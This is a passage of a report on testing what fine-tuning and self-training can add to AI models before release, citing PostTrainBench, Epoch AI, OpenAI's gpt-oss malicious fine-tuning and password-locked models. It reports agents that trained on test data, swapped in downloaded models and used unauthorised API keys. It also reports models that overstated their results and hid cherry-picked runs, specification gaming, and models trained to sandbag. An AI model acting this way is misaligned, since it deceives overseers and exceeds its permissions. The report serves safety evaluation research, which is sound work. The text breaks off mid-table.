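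| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| HealthBench-Easy (medical conversations) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

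The training roughly tripled the average score, but putting a few examples in the prompt produced about two thirds of that gain without changing the weights. Many of the base models' failures came from not answering in the required format. On GPQA, for instance, they scored far below the 25% expected from random guessing. A tester who gave the base models no examples would have badly underestimated them.

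The agent's whole lead over prompting comes from BFCL, which requires the model to write a call to a software function with exactly the right arguments. Examples in the prompt hardly helped there, while training raised the score by more than 70 points. On the other six benchmarks, the agent's models did about as well as the prompted base models, or worse. A tester could still have looked at the official versions of the same models, which scored even higher.

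The best individual runs beat the official versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's own version scores 67%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Google was aiming for a good general assistant and the agent for a single score, but someone with a harmful purpose may only need a model to be good at one thing. Results also varied widely, and the same agent averaged only 30.8% on BFCL across the four base models. A developer who tried one or two runs before release could easily miss the best that such an agent can do.

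These scores are already out of date, since newer models have replaced all the leading agents. Scores also depend on the software that runs the agent. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's own coding software and 7.7% in an open-source alternative. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), several later systems raised PostTrainBench results by organising the agent's work better. One keeps a tree of its attempts to build training data, and another separates planning, training and evaluation into steps. RSI-Dojo generates large numbers of post-training tasks, which developers can use to make a model better at training models. Better software or further training could therefore raise an agent's PostTrainBench score above its level before release.

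Some systems combine these changes to the harness with training. *SIA-W* first lets an agent improve its own tools and prompts, then updates the model's weights by reinforcement learning on the task. On LawBench's criminal-charge classification task, the combination scored 16 percentage points higher than changes to the harness alone. A tester who let the agent rewrite its harness but kept the weights fixed would have underestimated the final score by that amount.

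### Agents that cheat at training

Rank and colleagues found that agents sometimes cheated. Some trained on the test questions, and some downloaded a finished model from the internet and submitted it as their own. Others found API keys, the passwords that programs use to access paid services, and used them without permission to generate training data. Another language model checks each run for forbidden test data and substituted models, and any run it flags gets only the base model's score.

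Outside a benchmark, training on the test questions would produce a model that looks better than it is, so an operator might rely on it too much. Swapping in another model is worse for anyone relying on a pre-release test, because the new weights don't descend from the tested ones. Even a perfect theory of what self-training can add to the tested checkpoint would not predict what the replacement can do. The use of unauthorised keys also shows that an agent can get help from other models without its operator's agreement.

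### Inventing a new training method

PostTrainBench mostly involves applying known methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which the research group Epoch AI examined whether an agent could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Epoch AI chose the self-distillation method from Hübotter and colleagues, in which a model learns from feedback on its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen that paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

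Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for the extra time, Epoch AI estimated its gain at 15% of the human method's. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

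Both models reported better results than they had achieved, because they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky ones. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, but conclude that a person would have to check every result. An automatic loop that kept whichever version its agent recommended could go through many updates without improving.

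Newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the models by partly rebuilding the method, without crediting its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Models therefore seem to have trouble both thinking of training ideas and carrying them out. But this is a single task, and the human method is a debatable standard, since Adhinarta and colleagues found that its gains did not carry over to new programming problems.

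Models have done better on a smaller problem, training an image classifier as quickly as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made minor adjustments to an existing solution, such as cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75. Fable improved on a stronger starting solution. As the title indicates, it also gamed the task, following the letter of the instructions while defeating their purpose. The evaluation ran each solution 200 times, which makes it much harder to benefit from a lucky run.

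AI companies already use agents for this work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol worked from a fairly vague prompt. It also reports Anthropic's estimate that people now make fewer than 10% of the decisions about the direction of Claude's work. These are companies' accounts of their own products, and they are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's results unless most of the work needs little invention. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the evaluation group METR, reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

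OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model below such a threshold can still retrain another model for one skill. The agent in Irregular's experiment changed its own weights with ordinary fine-tuning, and the PostTrainBench agents needed only ten hours on one chip to retrain other models.

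## Fine-tuning before release as an estimate of later capability

A developer can estimate what later training might add to a model by doing some of that training before release and testing the result. Developers have done this mainly for open-weights models, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them and the developer cannot recall them. The testers are usually concerned with people who would retrain a model to do harm, rather than with models that train themselves, but the methods overlap. For example, OpenAI's testers used reinforcement learning, which most of the self-training systems also rely on.

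### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of other open-weights models had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. A refusal rate describes only the released version, and an attacker can train a model to stop refusing. The team therefore trained the model as an attacker might, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

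The OpenAI team assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The original training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The team also used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, which few attackers would have had at the time.

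OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It fine-tuned gpt-oss only for biology and cybersecurity. It judged that the model was far from its "High" threshold for self-improvement, and that a little more training would not change this because the model had already been trained on many software and research tasks. This would be harder to assume about a newer model, because RSI-Dojo can now generate training tasks for self-improvement.

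The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. They then trained a separate version for each domain. The biology version practised using a web browser, answering specialist questions, and finding mistakes that another OpenAI model, o3, had deliberately inserted into laboratory protocols.

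The cybersecurity version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. The model had a terminal and a web browser. The team blocked sites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

### What the training added

The team compared the trained models with o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its High threshold in both domains. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals.

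| Test | Trained gpt-oss compared with human experts | Trained gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about creating biological threats | Above the expert score of about 20% | Lower |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% | One point higher |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Below the expert score of 54% | Lower |
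| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Below the expert score of 36.4% | Lower |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | No human score | About 3 points lower |
| Breaking into simulated computer networks | No human score | Both 0% without hints |

In biology, the training raised scores substantially. On the written questions about threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model beat the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser, so testing the released model with a browser and without refusals would have revealed much of that improvement. Extra practice at finding errors in protocols did not bring the model up to expert level.

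In cybersecurity, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The original model had never refused these tasks, and a browser was little help with them. Even after training, the model never tried to browse in 74% of its attempts. It mostly failed for more general reasons, such as misjudging how long a tool would run or giving up too early on a promising approach. The team also tried fine-tuning the model on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and having it choose the best of several next steps. Neither added more than four percentage points.

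They then estimated what repeated attempts could achieve. The usual formula for pass@k assumes independent attempts, but a model that misunderstands a challenge may fail in the same way every time. The team allowed for this with an extra constant, α:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

If p is 10%, the model needs 14 attempts to reach 75% when α is 1, but 174 when α is 0.5. The team estimated from its measurements that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set.

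These results may underestimate what training on a single target can do. OpenAI trained one model on many hacking challenges and tested it on others, but did not test training on a single challenge. TTT-Discover later made the same model much better at writing fast graphics-chip code by training it on that problem alone. The same method might work less well for hacking, because an attempt may simply succeed or fail, while speed gives a graded score that training can gradually improve.

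### Why OpenAI released the model

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the maliciously trained versions did not reach the High threshold. To find out whether gpt-oss would make open-weights models in general more dangerous, OpenAI also compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of these came close to the maliciously trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little, if anything, to the biological capabilities already available.

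The comparison was uneven because the team did not train the other open models in the same way. This made those models look weaker than they could become, so it probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss would add. The true increase was probably smaller, which supports the decision to release. However, Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on comparisons like this. If each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases could reach a high level of risk without any one looking like a large step.

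The study is less convincing about missing knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material from the original training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had trained without that reduction. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little in the short term from further training on biology texts. But halving some datasets is very different from removing dangerous documents, and they also say that restoring the removed documents might have raised the scores further.

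Their prediction about refusals soon came true. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safety training have appeared since the release.

### What outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It added training data on protocol errors, created the test with unpublished protocols, and reported refusals separately from other failures. It also ran some of the experiments with repeated attempts and a better harness.

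OpenAI rejected a proposal to have the model choose the best of several answers in every test, because it expected little benefit. It also rejected a proposal to drop ProtocolQA, the test with published protocols. METR (2025) considered ProtocolQA especially important, because o3 had already beaten the expert scores on the other three biology tests. An early version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

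METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR was largely satisfied with the changes to the training and tests, but OpenAI still had not published clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or its reasons for them. Outsiders could therefore examine how OpenAI measured the model's abilities, but not what scores would have prevented its release.

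The review was also limited. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

METR also points out that a biology company could retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own work and publish the new weights, which other people could then train further. OpenAI's scenario left this possibility out. Nobody involved would need to have harmful aims or be able to do all the training alone. A self-training loop could have a similar effect if each new version became the starting point for the next, but OpenAI's test covered only one round of training from the original weights.

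### Narrower tests in 2026

Thinking Machines, an AI company that also sells a fine-tuning service, released an open-weights model called Inkling in July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives its size as 975 billion weights, more than eight times that of gpt-oss-120b. Before the release, the company fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity tasks. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the fine-tuned versions remained comparable to existing open-weights models and gave no new help with dangerous tasks.

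Thinking Machines calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but the training it describes only removed refusals and did not include the specialist training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. The gpt-oss results suggest that this omission might not matter much, since most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. But those results come from one older and much smaller model, and a new model might respond very differently to specialist training.

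Outside testers have also examined a closed model without its safeguards. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI provided several versions of the model, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. The versions shared one checkpoint, so comparing them could reveal capabilities that the safeguards blocked, but not those that more training would add.

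SecureBio found that, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. A model's refusals can therefore change between versions even before release, and tests of the early version would have been misleading about the later one.

Researchers increasingly agree that developers should fine-tune open-weights models before releasing them, but not on how to do it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls such tests a necessary step and lists other changes that developers need to consider, such as editing the weights directly or merging two models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

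### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

In all these tests, nobody knew the model's true maximum or could calculate how far the training had fallen short of it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities they could measure.

One of their models had seven billion weights and could program competently. They trained it to write good code when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a model with one billion weights. The researchers then fine-tuned it without the password to try to bring out the hidden ability. Because they knew its score with the password, they could measure how much of the ability they had recovered. For example, if a model scores 10% without the password, 60% with it, and 50% without it after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has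 recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

Researchers hid models' abilities in programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. When the answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a whole program.

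Good demonstrations in one area often unlocked abilities in others. When different subjects had different passwords, training on one subject still improved performance on the rest, and practice at programming helped unlock mathematics. But demonstrations from subjects that had never been locked were not very effective. A tester who trains a model only on harmless tasks could therefore miss an ability that the model hides only on dangerous ones.

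Poor demonstrations also limited what the training could recover. Locked models trained on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, learned to outperform it but often remained far below their own hidden level. More demonstrations of the same quality did not solve this. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, which could have led to a similar underestimate. The problem gets worse as models improve, because eventually neither people nor older models can supply demonstrations at the level being tested for.

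### When rewards recovered the ability, and when they failed

Testers without good demonstrations can use reinforcement learning. In one method, which resembles STaR, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model write 640 answers, fine-tuned it on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes.

Reinforcement learning worked much less well in mathematics. The locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics, so it rarely produced a correct answer that the training could reward. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a round of 640 attempts has about a 94% chance of containing no success. The 64 answers selected as best are then a random sample of failures. When the researchers trained a model to produce random text whenever the password was absent, reinforcement learning recovered none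 of its ability.

Training first on a few mediocre demonstrations often gave the model enough initial success for reinforcement learning to build on, and the model reached high accuracy in fewer steps than with rewards alone. The hardest case for a tester is a hidden ability with no good demonstrations and almost no early successes.

An ability can also be harder to unlock if it was locked throughout a model's original training rather than by fine-tuning. In a small experiment with simple number puzzles, Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking it then took two to four times as many examples, though the total was still small.

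Later researchers have combined password locks with circuit breaking, which trains a model's internal state, as well as its answers, to change when the password is missing. This is meant to make the hidden ability harder to recover. The test models in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) include one locked this way. The researchers first write the opening of the model's answer themselves, which recovers part of the hidden ability without any training. They then use the resulting change inside the model to find the components involved.

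### Hidden abilities and missing ones

All the password-locked models already had the ability the researchers were looking for. The experiments therefore show how well fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability, but not how well a short test predicts which abilities longer training could add. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their method may not indicate the harm a model could do after fine-tuning that expands its abilities.

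A tester can't tell from a failed training run whether a model already has an ability or needs much longer training to develop it. The locked mathematics model earned almost no rewards, even though it had the ability, which good demonstrations quickly revealed. The model trained on Manufactoria puzzles also earned no rewards at first, but it needed much longer training before it could solve the puzzles.

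Data filtering provides better examples of missing abilities, because developers remove the relevant material before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), language models trained without texts on dangerous biology still did poorly on that subject after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. A password-locked model, by comparison, could recover a hidden skill from one example, so a missing ability can be far harder to restore in a language model than a hidden one.

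The results for biological models are much less reassuring. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed virus proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. The models became worse at predicting the properties of virus proteins, as intended, but fine-tuning on sequences from the missing virus families restored their performance. For the largest model, with three billion weights, the computing for this fine-tuning cost only about $80.

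These findings contradict an assumption that some developers have relied on. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they could safely publish a model's weights. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had already reported that fine-tuning could quickly recover some of the excluded knowledge. The researchers' summary, Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, also says that some harmful knowledge may remain inside a filtered model, in which case filtering hid part of that knowledge rather than removing it.

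The protein models recovered with so little compute partly because someone gave them the missing data. A model that trained only on its own outputs would have no obvious way to reconstruct the sequences of viruses it had never seen. An agent with internet access might find those sequences if they were public, just as the PostTrainBench agents found their own training data. To estimate how much capability such an agent could add, testers would have to give their own training runs the same access to data as well as the same amount of compute.

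## When a pre-release test can bound what self-training will produce

A tester who trains a model before release would like to conclude that later training can't take it any further. Suppose the tester fine-tunes the starting checkpoint as far as the budget allows, then measures how well the result performs a dangerous task. After release, a self-training loop starts from the same checkpoint. The tester hopes that

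capability after the loop ≤ capability after the tester's own training.

The bound compares the best score that the tester's version of the model can reach with the best score that the self-training loop's version can reach, on the same tasks, with the same tools and the same number of attempts. If the tester's version succeeds at 12% of the tasks, the loop's version should succeed at no more than 12%.

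Five premises together support this bound:

- The tester's data are at least as good as the data the loop generates.
- The tester has at least as much computing as the loop.
- No better training method appears later.
- The loop gains no information that the tester lacked.
- The tester's trained model shows its full ability when tested.

The bound also assumes that better data and more computing never produce a worse model. Majority-vote training violates this assumption when it collapses, so the tester should report the best score of any saved copy of the model. If one of the premises fails, the bound may still hold (for example, good data can make up for a smaller budget), but the tester can no longer rely on it.

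### Whether the tester has the best data

Testers can choose data for the dangerous task, hire experts and use answers from stronger models. These are clear advantages over a self-training loop, which usually has another purpose and depends on what its own model writes. Training on curated mathematics problems gave a slightly higher score than training the same starting model on Absolute Zero's self-generated tasks.

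A loop's data can also become narrower over time. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on 48,000 mathematics problems. After training, the average number of different strategies it used per question had fallen from 3.24 to 2.66.

However, a self-training loop can produce data tailored to its model's current weaknesses, and a tester can't write those data in advance. In the self-distillation experiments on hard programming problems, each batch of error messages depended on what the partly trained model had just tried.

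Predicting which data will help is also hard. Training on mathematics raised the Qwen model's success on a puzzle called BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues then found that adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed its effect on a programming benchmark that allowed many attempts. The same mathematics data changed the performance of Qwen and Gemma models in opposite directions on many unrelated tasks. A tester could therefore collect excellent data on a dangerous subject and still miss an indirect gain from harmless data.

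### Whether the tester has enough computing

A large developer has far more chips than most people who will run its models. OpenAI's testers, for example, could consider an attacker with a million dollars to spend on computing. Extra computing also adds nothing once a self-training loop has stopped improving, and R-Zero's performance started to decline after three rounds.

But a test before release lasts weeks, while a released model could go on training for years. One operator can also publish improved weights for the next to train further. The computing used for reinforcement learning also has plenty of room to grow. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) to train R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, only 3.75% of the computing for the model's original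 training. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

If each round of a self-training loop trains on the previous round's output, the rounds have to run in order, so a tester with ten times as many chips may still be unable to complete a ten-month loop in one month.

### Whether a better method appears later

In one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, a small technical change, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, raised the estimated limit on its score from 0.52 to 0.61. If that estimate is right, no amount of extra computing would have taken the less precise version past 0.52. *Frontier Learning* (2026) describes a newer training method whose advantage on several puzzles doesn't come from longer answers or more computing.

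Estimates of how quickly methods improve vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about tenfold a year, with individual estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, and calls its own method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the rate might be 60-fold. All three concern the computing needed to train a model from scratch to a given level, so they are only a rough guide to progress in further training a finished model.

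A small operator may benefit much less than these averages suggest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* breaks down a 6,930-fold gain and attributes a factor of 2,700 to changes that help more at larger scale. Only the remaining factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. Epoch AI's experiment also found that models are still poor at inventing training methods.

The premise therefore seems reasonable for a loop that runs unattended for a month with fixed training code. It is much less reasonable for open weights, which people can still train years later with whatever methods exist by then.

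### Whether the loop learns something the tester could not know

A self-training loop that practises mathematics with a proof checker has no source of information that the tester lacks, because the tester can run the same checker. The same is true of self-play with a Python interpreter.

A pre-release test can't bound what self-training will produce once the model learns from events after release. Suppose an agent maintains a factory's control software and trains on six months of its own logs. The logs record which repairs worked on that factory's machines. A tester could build a simulated factory beforehand, but the simulation would contain only what its designers already knew.

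More training can't make up for missing trial results. If 1,000 designs look equally likely to work and only one does, a real trial that identifies it provides about ten bits of information. Without that result, a tester can train the model for as long as the budget allows, and the model's choice of design will still be a guess. Testers can give the model sample documents, which works fairly well for plain facts, but they can't supply the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

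### Whether the trained model shows its full ability

Fine-tuning recovered most of the hidden ability in many of the password-locked models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) notes that prompt-only tests give a lower bound on ability. It cites an argument that editing the model's weights or internal state gives a more conservative estimate, closer to an upper bound.

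Reinforcement learning can fail if a model avoids the answers that would earn a reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform. These models resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks, but fine-tuning on good examples quickly recovered their abilities. A tester should therefore try both kinds of training and use the higher score.

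Ordinary mistakes are probably a more common problem. A poor harness can hide much of what a model can do, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed, and training the weights won't necessarily reveal those abilities.

### Running the loop before release

The most direct remedy is for the developer to run the same self-training loop and test the resulting model. If the loop uses fixed code, a known budget and no outside data, most of the premises are true by design. The tester then mainly has to measure the trained model properly and account for differences between runs.

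Those differences can be small for a stable method. Khatri and colleagues repeated one reinforcement learning recipe three times, and the estimated limit on the model's score varied by at most 0.015. Agents that choose their own training data are much less predictable, as PostTrainBench showed.

For a loop with no planned end, the developer could train a private copy further than the public one. For example, the developer could train the private copy for 30 days, test it, and then let the public loop run for 30 days while the private copy continues. This would work only while the developer controls the public loop and both copies learn from similar data, so it wouldn't work for downloaded weights or for an agent that learns from its own users.

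### Extrapolating from short runs

A tester who lacks the resources to run the whole loop could run part of it and extrapolate the rest of the learning curve. Khatri and colleagues tested how well this works for reinforcement learning in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained a model with eight billion weights on mathematics problems and regularly measured its average score on 1,000 other problems from the same collection.

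They fitted the scores with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the compute used so far, and R(C) is the score at that point. R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

For example, suppose R₀ is 25%, A is 65%, B is 1.7 and C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours. The score is 45% after 5,000 hours, about 56% after 10,000 and about 62% after 20,000, and it never exceeds 65%. Someone who saw only the 11-point gain from the first doubling could easily expect too much from the next few.

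In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The later scores followed the prediction closely. The fitted ceiling was 0.645. They suggest an error margin of about 0.02 for such ceilings, based on the three repeated runs.

The predicted ceiling depended on the type of curve. A power law, which researchers commonly use for a model's original training, gave a ceiling of 1.0 for the same run, although the real scores levelled off near 0.65. Leaving out more of the early data lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve still gave 0.645. The power law would have overstated the danger in this case, but its instability alone makes it a poor basis for a safety decision.

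The ceiling depends on the method as well as the model. Longer answers and larger batches of problems both raised it but slowed progress at first, so a short comparison could lead a tester to choose the wrong method. Some methods also became unstable. The team's original recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so nobody could have used it to predict a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

These forecasts also covered a limited range. Most extrapolated to about twice the computing used for the fit, and one, with a larger model, to almost three times. The scores came from mathematics and programming problems like those in training. In runs with small batches, performance on separate benchmarks stalled while scores on these problems were still rising.

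Cheng and colleagues tested predictions for other kinds of tasks. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less reliable for programming and planning. A line that adds the same number of points for each doubling of computing fitted the mathematics-only run well. In the run that also included programming, the line increasingly overestimated the scores as progress slowed.

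This is a serious limitation for a safety test. Unless someone trains the loop on a dangerous task, any dangerous ability will be a side effect, and the curves predicted side effects badly.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula that predicts results for untested combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Its best predicted results closely matched the best measured ones, but the models had only 50 million to 680 million weights.

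### Predicting an ability before it appears

Curve fitting only works once scores have started to change. If a model fails every dangerous task, the fitted line will be flat, and it could stay flat until shortly before a sudden improvement. Scores on the Manufactoria puzzles followed this pattern.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for early signs of abilities that appear only once a model's original training has gone far enough. They found that fine-tuning on a task lowers this threshold, so the ability appears in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data lowers it further. By measuring this shift, they could estimate the threshold for models given only a few examples in the prompt.

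They describe the score as

score = a · max(E(D) − L, 0) + b.

L is the model's prediction error after its original training, so a lower L means a stronger model. E(D) is the threshold after fine-tuning on D examples, b is the score from guessing, and a is how quickly the score rises past the threshold. The threshold is modeled as E(D) = k(log D)^α + c, with k, α and c fitted to the data.

On a test with four choices per question, b is 25%. Suppose a is 100 points per unit of L, and the threshold is 1.8 with only a few examples in the prompt. A model with an L of 1.9 hasn't reached the threshold, so it scores 25%. If fine-tuning moves the threshold to 2.0, the same model scores 35%. Fine-tuning it and other weak models on smaller and smaller datasets would bring the threshold back down towards 1.8, and the tester could estimate that value without a stronger model.

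Snell and colleagues fitted their formula using only models with 3 billion weights, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. They could predict the threshold with models that had used about a quarter of the computing needed to reach it on the multiple-choice test MMLU (a ratio of 4.3) and on school mathematics (3.9). The models had to use about half for judging whether sentences are grammatical (2.3) and for everyday knowledge (1.9).

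The team contrasts this with OpenAI's forecasts for abilities that had already appeared, which used a thousandth of the final model's compute. They also applied the method to a set of hard programming problems, of which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved 0.16%. They predicted the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. No larger Llama 2 model existed to test the prediction.

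The method predicts the effect of a larger original training run, so it doesn't directly predict what a self-training loop will do. Snell and colleagues also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or just brings out an ability it already has. An unusually good response to a little fine-tuning would still be a useful warning.

### Adding a safety margin

Another remedy is to assume that the model will improve by some amount after the test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), when the usual improvements were better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. They recommended treating test results as a lower bound and leaving a "safety buffer" between the level at which developers apply protective measures and the level they consider dangerous.

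To compare improvements, they used the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much original training compute a model would need to perform equally well without the improvement. For example, suppose a better prompt raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and a similar model would need five times as much original training compute to reach 55% without the prompt. The prompt's compute-equivalent gain is then 5.

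Most of the improvements reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much computing as the original training. In one example, an early form of self-training, models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, then trained on the solutions that Python confirmed were correct. The smallest model then outperformed one that had used 22 times as much computing but hadn't trained on the puzzles. The fine-tuning took about 0.04% as much computing as the original training, not counting the computing used to write the puzzles.

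Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and warned against trusting any single one. A very large gain can simply mean that more of the original training hardly improves performance on a task. For one combination of fine-tuning and voting, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million on competition mathematics. They thought some of these extrapolated figures were implausibly high. They also didn't know how gains combine, or whether there is a limit to the total.

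Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives a newer central estimate of about 10, with a range from 1 to 100, for models trained to reason at length before answering. In the Claude models it examined, roughly half of the gain came from training and half from longer thinking. The estimate is based on few models and on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from.

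A gain measured on a small model may not apply to a large one, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as a function of the amount of computing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites the paper's example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's gain over an older design was about 6 in small experiments and 28 with 100 times as much computing.

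### A worked example of a margin

In a hypothetical example, a tester trains a model that then scores 30% on a set of dangerous tasks. In the last part of training, each doubling of compute added 3 percentage points to the score. The tester expects a self-training loop to use 100 times as much compute.

Since log₂(100) is about 6.6, the loop will go through about 6.6 more doublings. At 3 points each, these add about 20 points, so the tester should plan for a score of 50%.

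The answer depends heavily on whether the trend continues.

| What happens after the test | Score at 100 times the tested computing |
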